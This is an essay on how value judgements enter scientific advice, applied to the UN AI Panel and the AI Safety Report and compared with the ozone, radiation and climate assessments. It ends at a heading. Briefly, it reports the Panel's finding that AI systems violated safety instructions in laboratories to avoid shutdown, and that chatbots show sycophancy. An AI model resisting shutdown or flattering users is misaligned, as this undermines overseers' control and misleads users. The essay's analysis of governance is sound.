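Suppose a panel has to decide whether to report that a model can help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. If *p* is the probability that this is true, *A* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* is the harm from a missed danger, then reporting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *A* and staying silent has an expected harm of *p* × *M*. Reporting is therefore better when *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *M*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the panel should report at any probability above 50%. If a missed danger is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5%, and if a false alarm is 19 times as bad, it rises to 95%. Two panels that agree on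 the facts and both put the probability at 30% could therefore reach opposite decisions because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

One solution is to publish the 30% and let governments apply their own thresholds, a division of labour that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended in 1956. It particularly suits a body that advises 193 states, because a false alarm may harm a country with a large AI industry far more than a country without one. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who states that the probability is 30% has accepted a hypothesis about the probability, and must again decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough.

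Rudner's answer is correct but proves less than he wanted. A panel that is unsure about the 30% can publish a range, and an error of a few points usually matters less than a wrong yes or no. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), agrees with the critics who faulted Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for people who advise governments, because practical pressures force them to make value judgements. For example, "likely" on the IPCC's scale starts at 66%, so an author who believes that a probability lies between 60% and 75% has to choose whether to use the word, and either choice could mislead somebody.

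Another philosopher, Gregor Betz, proposes that scientists qualify their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them, and cites the IPCC as a body that does so. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims, so the problem returns. Heavy qualification also makes advice less useful. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Hardly any evidence could refute that sentence, but a minister cannot tell from it whether the Panel means a chance of one in ten or one in a million.

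### Judgements that policymakers never see

Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that even publishing a probability does not keep values out of science, because they enter earlier. Researchers can make mistakes when they choose a method, classify their data or interpret the results, and in her view they should weigh the consequences of error at each step.

Her main case is a study in which researchers gave the pollutant dioxin to groups of 50 female rats. Pathologists evaluated the liver slides three times. They could not be fully blind to the dose, because the livers of rats on the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning. Routinely counting borderline growths as cancer would make dioxin look more dangerous, and routinely excluding them would make it look safer.

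Scientists then disagreed about what the results meant. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in tumours, and some took this as evidence of a threshold below which dioxin does not cause cancer. Others pointed out that 50 rats are too few to reveal a 1% rise in cancer, though such a rise would matter a great deal in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a threshold set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States. A regulator who saw only the final estimate would have adopted one of these assumptions without knowing it.

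AI evaluations involve similar choices. METR's time horizons, for instance, can use a 50% or an 80% success rate. An assessor who worries most about missing a danger has reason to prefer 50%, while one who worries about exaggerating what agents can do has reason to prefer 80%.

Even proposals for a purely technical panel involve value judgments. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) wanted the UN Panel's work to be objective and technocratic rather than "value-laden", but they also wanted one of its working groups to agree on a definition of risk and provide possible thresholds for evaluating it. Evidence alone cannot determine how much risk is too much, although a panel could offer several thresholds and explain the trade-offs of each.

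Experts who take the consequences of error seriously can also overcorrect. Contessa, in *On the Mitigation of Inductive Risk*, describes "precautionary cascades", in which researchers err on the side of caution and the advisers who review their studies, unaware of this, do the same. If three successive groups each raised an estimate of danger by half, the final estimate would be more than three times the original. Contessa thinks disclosing these adjustments would help but might overwhelm reviewers with detail. He wants scientific communities and advisory bodies to share responsibility for these judgements.

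For Douglas, experts may use values to decide how much evidence to require, but not to decide directly whether a claim is true. Values hardly matter when the chance of error is tiny. The line between assessment and management therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. Experts have to decide which errors to guard against, but they can disclose their main decisions and leave the choice of policy to governments.

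### Hazard, risk and the glyphosate dispute

Two expert bodies reached apparently contradictory conclusions about the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015. In March the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. Contessa notes that wrongly clearing glyphosate would lead to more cancer, while wrongly condemning it could lead to excessive regulation or a ban.

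The two bodies had partly answered different questions. IARC assesses hazard, which is whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure. Its categories reflect the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the danger, and it puts red meat in the same category as glyphosate. EFSA also estimates the risk at the amounts people take in, and it set a daily intake it considered safe. A hazardous substance may pose little risk if people encounter only traces of it.

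EFSA also disagreed with IARC about the hazard itself, so that popular explanation is incomplete. IARC relied on publicly available studies and considered commercial weedkillers, which contain other chemicals. EFSA concentrated on glyphosate alone and also used unpublished studies from manufacturers. The two bodies also interpreted some of the same mouse experiments differently. IARC gave weight to signs that tumours became more common as the dose rose, whereas EFSA stressed that individual dose groups did not differ significantly from untreated animals. On Douglas's account, the choice between such tests should depend partly on which error would do more harm, though this does not show that either body chose its test for that reason.

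Neither body set policy, but both findings had legal consequences. California law requires the state to list substances that IARC identifies as causing cancer, and the state added glyphosate in 2017. Federal courts later blocked the cancer warnings that the listing would have required. The EU, relying on its own agencies, renewed its approval of glyphosate in 2017 and again in 2023.

Laboratory findings about AI, like IARC's classifications, identify hazards but do not measure risk. The UN Panel reports that AI systems have violated safety instructions in laboratories to avoid shutdown. The risk depends on how often systems do this in ordinary use, what they have access to and whether anyone can stop them. The Panel says that evaluators must examine the deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, and not just the model. A regulator who mistook a hazard finding for an estimate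 of risk might ban a system that safeguards had made tolerable, while one who insisted on data from real use might get them only after the harm had occurred.

### Honest brokers and a negotiated boundary

Even if experts cannot be free of values, they must decide how to deal with the people they advise. In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles. A pure scientist publishes findings without regard to any decision. A science arbiter answers policymakers' factual questions, such as whether current safeguards stop users from obtaining instructions for a weapon. An issue advocate argues for one option, such as licensing. An honest broker sets out a range of options and their likely consequences, including options the expert dislikes. Pielke thinks the first two roles suit questions on which people share goals and the science is fairly certain.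 Where values conflict, he wants experts to choose openly between advocacy and brokering, and he warns against "stealth" advocates who present a political preference as a scientific result.

Pielke argues in *To Assess or to Advocate* that a neutral IPCC would act as a science arbiter, answering empirical questions about trends, causes and projections. Both AI panels mostly answer questions of this kind. Neither has yet acted as an honest broker by comparing policy options such as licensing, liability rules and compulsory incident reports, although a non-prescriptive mandate allows it. The UN Panel could start with its planned brief on governance instruments and their effectiveness.

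In *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, Carrier (2021) proposes something close to Pielke's broker. Advisers would state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and draw up several policy packages for different goals. An AI panel might prepare one package for a government that mainly wants to prevent catastrophic misuse and another for one that mainly fears dependence on foreign companies. This would help ministers who do not know their options. It would also give the panel influence over which options ministers consider, since a plan it left out might never reach the cabinet.

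Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, doubts that the boundary between science and policy is fixed in advance. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), her study of scientific advisers to American regulators, she described how experts, officials and interest groups negotiate over which questions count as scientific. The label matters because it gives scientists authority over the answer. Jasanoff found that advice held up better when the process allowed this negotiation than when it required strict separation. In later work, she added that countries differ in where they expect the boundary to be.

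The IPCC has negotiated this line over a single chart. In 2001 it used colours that deepened with rising temperature to show when different kinds of climate damage would set in, so that governments could judge for themselves what counted as dangerous. A reviewer for the US government thought even this came too close to prescription, while other reviewers found the chart too conservative. For the next report, a German reviewer wanted the IPCC to address the emerging political target of 2 °C. When governments met to approve a later version of the chart, Britain, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing its dotted lines to make it look neutral.

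Governments do not approve the AI panels' texts, so the panels' members and writers decide among themselves where scientific assessment ends and policy recommendation begins. This prevents diplomats from altering the findings, but states that disagree about where to draw that line will discover their disagreement only after publication.

### Recommendations in the UN Panel's report

Section 3.7 of the preliminary report, on management and governance, is the part most likely to strain the UN Panel's mandate. A workable test of whether a sentence assesses risk or recommends policy is whether people who want opposite policies could accept it once they had seen the evidence. The Panel's finding that the real-world effectiveness of governance instruments is rarely measured passes this test, because a minister who wants more regulation and one who wants less could both accept it and draw different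 conclusions.

In the same section, the Panel describes a "balanced approach" that would combine binding legislation and other hard law with soft law. Although the Panel names no particular law and writes "would" rather than "should", calling the approach "balanced" amounts to recommending it, because hardly any government wants an unbalanced one. Neither people who favour only voluntary measures nor those who think such measures distract from binding law could accept that recommendation. The Panel cites no source for the sentence and admits elsewhere that evidence on how well these instruments work is thin. It could have written that governments use both kinds and that little research compares the results.

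The Panel then calls structured dialogue between developers, states and scientists "critical". It describes existing venues, from AI summits to standards bodies, as partial and ad hoc, and presents a UN-based platform as "one promising option". An honest broker could mention that option, and the Panel does say it would complement the other venues. However, the Panel gives no drawbacks, cites no sources and does not consider whether strengthening an existing venue would work better. A panel that the UN created is also a poor judge of whether the UN should host the discussion, especially after the United States had objected that the organisation was exceeding its mandate.

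Wording alone does not reliably show whether a statement assesses risk or recommends policy. The statement that the unit of evaluation "must be the deployed system" sounds more prescriptive than any of these passages, but it is about what makes a test valid. People with opposed aims could accept it, even if developers would have to pay for broader tests once a regulator adopted it.

Critics can easily quote the three bullet points, although these do not turn a long assessment into advocacy and no legislature is likely to act on them. The Panel could have avoided this problem by having someone check each statement about governance for a missing source or an unstated goal.

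### The dispute over the definition

A panel can also influence policy through how it describes AI, without recommending anything. Salvaggio complains that the UN Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it, and he expects countries without their own AI research to rely on the Panel's account. He objects for the same reason to the Panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Companies trained and released those chatbots, and a regulator who began with the companies' decisions would examine the training data, the behaviour that training rewards and the design of the interface.

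Salvaggio sees Bengio's concern with existential risk in the definition, but his own history of the wording suggests a different origin. The OECD removed both "human-defined" and "designed to operate" from its definition in November 2023, almost two years before the UN created the Panel. The EU then restored only the reference to design. The change also has a scientific reason, since models can acquire tendencies in training that nobody specified, and a definition limited to human-defined objectives might not cover them.

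A definition of AI also does not have to determine who is responsible for it. The EU's AI Act defines providers and deployers separately from AI systems and places duties on both. A legislature that borrowed the UN Panel's wording could do the same. Salvaggio's point about attention is stronger. Readers who repeatedly read about what AI does will think less about who built it, and may look for remedies in the wrong place. The Panel could stay within its mandate and still name developers wherever the evidence supports it, much as the IPCC attributes warming to human activity.

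### Chairs who campaign

Bengio leads one assessment and helps to lead the other while publicly calling for stronger oversight of AI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He also signed a call for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI, which Maria Ressa, now his co-chair on the UN Panel, presented at the UN in September 2025. The General Assembly appointed both of them to the Panel five months later, when their views were already public.

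Bengio tries to keep his role as chair separate from his role as a researcher. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch of the second Safety Report, quotes him as saying that slow progress in managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He then said, as a researcher, that countries had a rational interest in reaching an international agreement. Still, he made both remarks in the same interview, and many readers will not remember which role he was speaking in each time.

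There are good reasons to let chairs campaign. People who have studied frontier AI for years usually have opinions about it, and a ban on campaigning would favour those who keep theirs private. When readers know a chair's views, they can check the report for bias towards them. Douglas also holds that scientists are morally responsible for what they do as scientists, which makes it awkward to demand silence from someone who believes a danger is grave. The Safety Report's figure for the tasks that agents can complete was more cautious than the UN Panel's, which is slightly reassuring. One figure proves little, but such comparisons are better evidence of whether a report is biased than a chair's signature on a letter.

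The argument from inductive risk strengthens this objection. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the Safety Report, so he can decide how much evidence a borderline warning needs. His campaigning suggests that he considers a missed danger much worse than a false alarm. He could be honest and still approve a sentence that an equally competent chair with other priorities would cut. Governments that fear false alarms more than he does would have a reason to discount the report, even where its evidence is sound.

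Public trust is another concern. Pielke asks readers to imagine a federal statistical agency that promoted the president's policies with every unemployment report. The comparison is too harsh, because Bengio makes his appeals outside the Safety Report, but people may distrust its findings either way. Climate scientists appear to hold themselves to a stricter standard. In interviews for *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?*, IPCC authors applied the ideal of keeping values out of science to their public engagement as well as their advice. The interviews also showed tension between that ideal and their sense of moral responsibility and wish to be useful to policymakers.

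The UN Panel depends less on one person because its 40 members decide on the text together. But Ressa has campaigned for firmer rules as well, so the two co-chairs do not balance each other on that question. Both panels could let their chairs speak freely and give the final say on disputed warnings to a member who has taken no public position on regulation. This matters more for the Safety Report, because its chair can overrule everyone else.

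## How scientific assessments led to rules on ozone, radiation and climate

Governments have been turning expert assessments into rules since the 1950s, and three cases have run long enough to compare with what people hope the AI panels will do. Assessments of the ozone layer helped bring about binding phase-outs of industrial chemicals. Assessments of radiation underlie the dose limits that protect hospital and nuclear workers. The IPCC's reports informed the main climate treaties, yet emissions kept rising. None of the scientists involved could make rules, so the results depended on who took up their findings and what those people stood to gain or lose.

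### Ozone: agreement before proof

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners, rise to the upper atmosphere, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, while their proposal was still a hypothesis. Consumers had already cut their demand for sprays by more than half, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007), which compares the ozone and climate treaties.

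The European Community refused to follow, arguing that the science did not justify the cost. It relied heavily on data from its own chemical companies. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that his team once came across an official Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer of CFCs.

*Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, an assessment of nearly 1,100 pages by about 150 scientists of various nationalities, was the main scientific basis for the negotiations. It concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone, but the evidence had serious gaps. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss over the middle latitudes. The computer models' predictions changed each time scientists refined them, and the few readings of ultraviolet radiation at ground level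 showed a fall. British researchers had reported in 1985 that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Most scientists considered this "ozone hole" an anomaly because the models had not predicted it.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before there was proof that CFCs were depleting the ozone layer. The treaty froze consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and required halving it by the end of the century. Six months after the signing, an international review called the Ozone Trends Panel announced ozone losses of 1.7% to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere, according to NJIT's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. The review also established that CFCs and related chemicals were responsible. The models behind the treaty had underestimated the damage.

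*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) calls shared scientific understanding a "necessary precondition" for progress on climate, biodiversity and radiation. The ozone case supports a weaker version of that claim. The United States acted alone without a shared understanding. The treaty did require a common assessment, but not settled science. Negotiators agreed on what scientists knew and how much they did not know, then decided that waiting was riskier than acting.

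### The clause that let the ozone rules tighten

A change to a treaty normally binds only the states that ratify it, which can take years. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* has a faster procedure for chemicals that it already controls:

1. At least every four years, the parties review the controls. They must convene expert panels at least a year beforehand, and the panels report within a year.
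2. On the basis of these assessments, the parties may consider an "adjustment", such as an earlier phase-out date. The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others.
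4. The adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notification.

Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that states must ratify, so the parties gave up their individual veto only over the pace of cuts they had already accepted in principle.

The parties used the adjustment procedure almost at once. In London on 29 June 1990, on the basis of the first assessments, they adopted the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), which replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. The adjustments came into force just over eight months later, on 7 March 1991. At Copenhagen in 1992 the parties brought the phase-out forward to 1996. Developing countries received ten extra years and a fund to cover the additional cost of complying. Together, adjustments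 and amendments expanded the treaty from eight controlled chemicals to more than 90.

The panels wrote for the people who would make these decisions. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP)'s *Annex VI*, the first terms of reference, called for the science panel to produce chapters of 50 to 100 pages, each with a five-page summary, and a ten-page executive summary in a style that policymakers could use. UNEP's *Assessment Panel Overview* lists three panels today, covering science, environmental effects, and technology and economics.

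The technology panel may have done the most to change the rules. In 1979, the Rand Corporation concluded that the United States could cut its use of CFCs by at most 25% at any price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put the maximum at 50%. Both studies drew on industry surveys and interviews, and people who wanted deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to dispute them. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology), the policy scholar Edward Parson explains how the treaty's panel overcame this problem. It set up a working group for each major use, such as refrigeration or solvents, and recruited mostly from companies that used CFCs. It excluded the producers until 1990 because negotiators distrusted them.

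The companies sent good people because the treaty already required a 50% cut and they needed help to achieve it. Members had enough overlapping expertise to check one another's claims, and their differing commercial interests gave them a reason to do so. For example, firms selling alternatives wanted a fast transition, while firms that would have to buy them did not. The panel repeatedly reported that industry could cut further and faster than governments had believed, and its findings were usually right or slightly too cautious. But where companies thought they could still block new controls, they took little serious part and the reports were weak. In this case, adopting a first rule made the later assessments much better, although people often assume that assessment has to come before regulation.

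### Substitutes and national interest

CFCs were also unusually easy to give up. DuPont, the largest producer, patented a process for making the leading alternative in 1980 and applied for more than 20 related patents around the time of the Protocol, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. In 1988, the head of DuPont's CFC division described a potential "billion-pound market". American industry began to accept international controls in 1986, as work on substitutes advanced. Sunstein considers the reasons for this change unclear, but mentions public relations, the low profits on CFCs and the chance to beat foreign competitors with new products.

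Benedick gives more credit to the treaty. He says that its targets were initially beyond the best available technology, and that the certainty of a shrinking market led companies to invest in alternatives. AT&T, for instance, helped develop a citrus-based solvent for cleaning circuit boards. Benedick negotiated the treaty and so had reason to praise it, but the two accounts are compatible. Chemists had identified promising substitutes for some uses before 1987, and the rules gave companies a reason to commercialise these and look for others. In March 1988, DuPont refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. It reversed its position three weeks later, after the Ozone Trends Panel reported.

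The American government also expected to gain. Its economists found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, and officials estimated that ozone loss would cause more than five million additional deaths from the disease by 2165. Sunstein argues that the treaty's terms would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country had joined. If so, the science mattered partly because a powerful state learned from it that its own citizens were in danger.

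The result is the best evidence that this kind of system can work. Emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals have fallen by more than 95%. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that the 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world. Unusual weather made the 2026 hole the largest in a decade, but a NASA scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) estimated that it could have been one to two million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. The panels are still at work, and the next full scientific assessment is scheduled for 31 December 2026, according to a timetable from NOAA, the American atmospheric agency.

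### Radiation: one dose limit from evidence to law

Radiation rules involve more institutions. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) reviews the evidence. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a charity whose members are independent experts, recommends limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) turns these into standards, and national legislators or regulators make them binding.

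The General Assembly created UNSCEAR in 1955, when fallout from bomb tests was causing international concern. According to Velasco and colleagues, 31 member states nominate its experts and the UN's regular budget pays for its work, which gives it steadier funding than the IPCC has. UNSCEAR is not allowed to consider economic effects or policy options, so others have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

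The dose limit for people who work with radiation shows how this happens. Scientists measure dose in sieverts, a unit that reflects biological harm. The average person receives two to three millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year from natural sources. Until 1990 the ICRP recommended a limit of 50 millisieverts a year for workers. New studies of survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan indicated that radiation was more dangerous than scientists had thought.

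| Stage | Body and year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | UNSCEAR, 1988 | A dose of one sievert received at once adds roughly 4% to 11% to the lifetime risk of dying from cancer |
| Recommendation | ICRP, 1991 | At most 20 millisieverts a year averaged over five years, and 50 in any single year |
| International standard | IAEA and partner organisations, 1996 | The same limits as the ICRP |
| Binding law | European Union, 1996 | At most 100 millisieverts over five years, and 50 in any single year |
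| Binding law | United States, 1991 | At most 50 millisieverts a year |

The ICRP had to use its own judgment to set a limit from UNSCEAR's figures. Workers receive small doses over many years, and UNSCEAR thought that such exposure was between two and ten times less harmful per unit than a large dose received at once. The ICRP chose two, the cautious end of the range, and estimated that workers' risk of fatal cancer was about 4% per sievert. A person who received 20 millisieverts every year from the age of 18 to 65 would accumulate 0.94 sieverts, which would raise their risk of dying from cancer by just under 4 percentage points. At the old limit of 50 millisieverts, the increase would be about 9 points.

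The ICRP judged the lower figure to be the most a worker should have to tolerate, although employers must also keep doses as far below the limit as reasonable. This was an unelected body's value judgement about acceptable deaths. If the ICRP had divided by ten instead of two, the old limit would have meant an extra risk of about 2%, and it might have seen no reason to lower the limit. Its estimate of the risk had also risen roughly threefold since 1977, while the limit fell by a factor of two and a half, so the rule did not follow automatically from the evidence.

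The recommendation became binding only at the last stage, when governments put it into law. The IAEA's standards bind the agency's own operations and projects that it assists, but other states may adopt, change or ignore them. The EU put the ICRP's limits into a directive that member states had to apply by 2000, and in 2013 it tightened the normal limit to 20 millisieverts in any single year. The United States had just revised its own rules when the ICRP's recommendation appeared, and it kept its limit of 50 millisieverts. In 2012 its Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to pursue a change to the lower figure. An American radiographer's legal limit could therefore be 2.5 times that of a German doing the same job, even though both countries had the same scientific assessment.

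The division of labour protects UNSCEAR's reputation, because people who dislike a limit can complain to the ICRP or their own government instead. It is also slow. Twelve years passed between UNSCEAR's 1988 report and the EU's deadline for applying the new limit. Such a delay is tolerable when the hazard stays the same and employers can reduce doses in the meantime, but a rule on frontier AI that took as long would apply to very different systems from those assessed.

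### Climate reports and climate treaties

The ozone negotiations helped create the IPCC. In 1987, Benedick recommended an assessment body for climate similar to the one for ozone, in place of a small and largely self-selected group of advisers. Some officials in the Reagan administration who usually opposed environmental measures supported him because they expected governments to gain more control over the science, which environmental groups feared.

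Since then, major reports have preceded each of the main treaties:

- The first IPCC report came out in 1990. It calculated that emissions of long-lived greenhouse gases would have to fall by more than 60% immediately to keep their concentrations at that year's level. Two years later, governments adopted the UN climate convention, in which rich countries accepted only a non-binding aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.
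- The second report, in 1995, found "a discernible human influence on global climate". The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised countries binding targets that together amounted to a cut of about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012.
- The fifth report, in 2013 and 2014, stressed that warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide people emit over time, so emissions must eventually fall to net zero. The Paris Agreement of 2015 adopted the aim of balancing emissions and removals in the second half of the century. It obliges each country to submit a climate plan but lets the country choose its own target, and there is no penalty for missing it.

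The timing does not prove that the reports caused the treaties, because governments also planned the two processes to fit together. The Paris text on net zero is better evidence of scientific influence, since negotiators adopted a target whose logic came from the science. Governments still decided how weak the obligations would be.

Governments adopted the 1.5°C limit before asking the IPCC to report on what it would involve. Small island states had campaigned for years to have the limit recognised, and the Paris Agreement made it an aim alongside the firmer goal of staying well below 2°C. The IPCC's special report of October 2018 found that meeting the limit would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Two months later, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait blocked a proposal for the UN climate conference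 to "welcome" the report.

The IPCC report had more effect in countries that already had a way of using it. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 had created an expert committee to advise on the national target, and ministers asked this committee to consider the new evidence. The IPCC had not prescribed a British target, but the committee used the report's global findings to recommend net zero by 2050. Parliament made that target binding in June 2019, eight months after the report was published.

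Emissions, however, rose from about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 1990 (IPCC) to 58.4 billion in 2025 (UNEP's latest *Emissions Gap Report*). The 2025 total was 0.1 billion tonnes lower than in 2024, but Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026) gives an uncertainty of 5.5 billion tonnes either way, so nobody can tell whether emissions have peaked. Over the past decade, they fell in 63 countries and rose in 124.

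UNEP has concluded that the world can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C without first exceeding it for a substantial period. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that the lowest-overshoot path would require emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, while countries' current pledges would reduce them by 11% to 15%. Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, compared with projections above 3°C at the time of the Paris Agreement, so policy and cheaper clean energy have made some difference. It is impossible to say precisely how much of that difference is due to the assessments.

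### Why climate targets changed more than emissions

Sunstein argues that countries acted on their own costs and benefits. Influential studies suggested that the United States would spend far more on complying with Kyoto than it would gain, even if everyone else complied too. China and India accepted no binding cuts. On this account, scientists can influence targets because they are easy to announce, but the actual cuts depend on interests that no report can change. Daniel Magraw, an environmental law specialist who responded to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objected that it played down the differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. The second objection matters less than it seems, because Sunstein's argument is about what officials believed, whether or not their figures were right.

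Sunstein, however, was too pessimistic in expecting widespread failure to meet the Kyoto targets. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in a 2016 study that all 36 countries that took full part in the first period complied, although nine emitted more than their targets allowed and had to buy credits. The larger weakness was the treaty's coverage, since the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew.

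Parson blamed the way the IPCC assessed solutions. Its working group on reducing emissions drew mainly on academics and organised its chapters around broad topics instead of specific industrial problems. Few experts from companies took part, and the lengthy review, including line-by-line approval, gave them little reason to. The resulting reports were too general to help cement makers or ministries that wanted to regulate them. Parson thought smaller panels on particular technologies could do better.

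Benedick, who had insisted that his own delegation never overstate the case on ozone, adds that some campaigners exaggerated the climate danger after the hot summer of 1988. He says this provoked a backlash from industry and left the American public indifferent when disaster did not quickly follow. The exaggeration may have harmed support for climate policy in the United States, but it can hardly explain why emissions rose in more than a hundred other countries.

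Cost seems to be the most important factor. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, while Sunstein observes that aerosol cans were not central to anyone's daily life. Parson's explanation is compatible with this, because better technical advice can reduce costs. But his account of the ozone panel suggests a limit to what a similar panel on climate could have achieved, because companies shared their expertise when they were already facing binding cuts, and most companies that emit greenhouse gases were not.

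### What makes an assessment influential

In *Global Environmental Assessments: Information and Influence* (2006), Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson used case studies to explain why some assessments changed what people did while many others had little effect. They found that influence depends on whether potential users see an assessment as salient, credible and legitimate. Users see an assessment as salient if it bears on a decision they face, credible if they are convinced its claims are probably true, and legitimate if they consider the process behind it fair, including to people who share their interests and views.

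The same report can have these qualities for one audience and lack them for another. When Benedick's team raised the ozone problem early in the negotiations, an Indian diplomat dismissed it as a "rich man's problem" that needed a rich man's solution, a view he could hold without doubting the chemistry. Money for substitutes and a longer timetable later gave developing countries a reason to take part, which more scientific detail about atmospheric chlorine would not have done.

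Efforts to improve one quality can damage another. The IPCC's approval process makes its summaries more legitimate to governments, but the delay can make them less useful for urgent decisions. Admitting industry experts gave the ozone technology panel more credibility and salience, but put its legitimacy at risk until the mix of rival interests reassured people. Mitchell and his colleagues therefore treated assessment as a process of communication between experts and users, with the published report as only one part.

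Their finding helps explain why an assessment goes unused, but it is harder to use for prediction. People tend to call a report credible when they like its conclusions, so an observer who asks them afterward may attribute the report's influence to its credibility when they simply agreed with it. A panel can partly avoid this error by asking officials in advance which decisions they expect to make and whose evidence they would accept.

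In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what values policy should serve. When governments are uncertain, they turn to these experts, who can then define the problem and the range of solutions. Haas argued that a community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials did this for ozone. Its members worked inside bodies such as the US Environmental Protection Agency and UNEP, so they could bring their shared view directly into national positions and the negotiations.

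Other scholars thought Haas gave too much credit to agreement among scientists. Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the evidence before Montreal supported several policies, and that intermediaries shaped the outcome by deciding how to present that evidence. Reiner Grundmann, comparing ozone with climate in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, emphasized scientists who campaigned openly and their alliances outside science more than Haas had. Benedick's account of the gaps in the evidence supports these critics on the timing, since governments agreed to the treaty before scientists had proof. Haas's argument about access is still convincing, because the scientists had allies in office who understood their work. Without those allies, the 1985 assessment might have had no more effect than the 1979 studies.

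The AI panels have produced reports faster than they have built a network of this kind. The government nominees who advise the International AI Safety Report are the beginning of one. But the communities Haas described also shared a view of what policy should achieve, and AI researchers disagree about policy goals as much as they do about the evidence.

### How far frontier AI resembles these cases

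Assessments changed rules most when someone with legal power had to consider them and could act on them. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had to review their controls, and British ministers could consult a statutory committee. The IPCC reported to governments that could praise a finding without including it in their obligations. Both AI panels are in the same position as the IPCC, because no treaty requires states to respond to them.

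It also helped when an important state expected to benefit from a rule even if it acted alone. Sunstein's comparison suggests asking whether this is true of each AI rule separately. A country might gain from requiring developers to protect their models against theft, even if its rivals did not, because its companies and citizens would be safer. A limit on model capabilities is closer to Kyoto, since a country that adopted it alone could lose business and military advantage while remaining exposed to models from abroad. A panel's findings are therefore more likely to lead to the first kind of rule than the second, even if the evidence for both is equally strong.

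#### Few developers

Regulating frontier AI would mean supervising only a few companies, which makes it more like regulating CFCs than carbon dioxide. DuPont alone had about a quarter of the world market for CFCs in the late 1970s, whereas greenhouse gases come from countless vehicles, farms and factories. But CFCs were a minor and not very profitable business for DuPont, and it could sell a replacement. Frontier models are the main business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and no safer product offers the same capabilities. The nearest equivalent to a CFC substitute would be a safeguard that reduces the danger while letting the company keep selling the model.

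The ozone technology panel is a useful precedent for assessing such safeguards. Velasco and colleagues write that earlier panels never fully confronted how to use private-sector expertise while managing conflicts of interest. The ozone panel managed this with some success by recruiting companies that would have to live with the results and balancing them against one another. An AI panel could also recruit banks, hospitals and security firms that use frontier models, as well as the developers. But these firms would know less about how the models work than refrigerator makers knew about their coolants, so they would be less able to expose a developer's weak claims.

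#### Fast change

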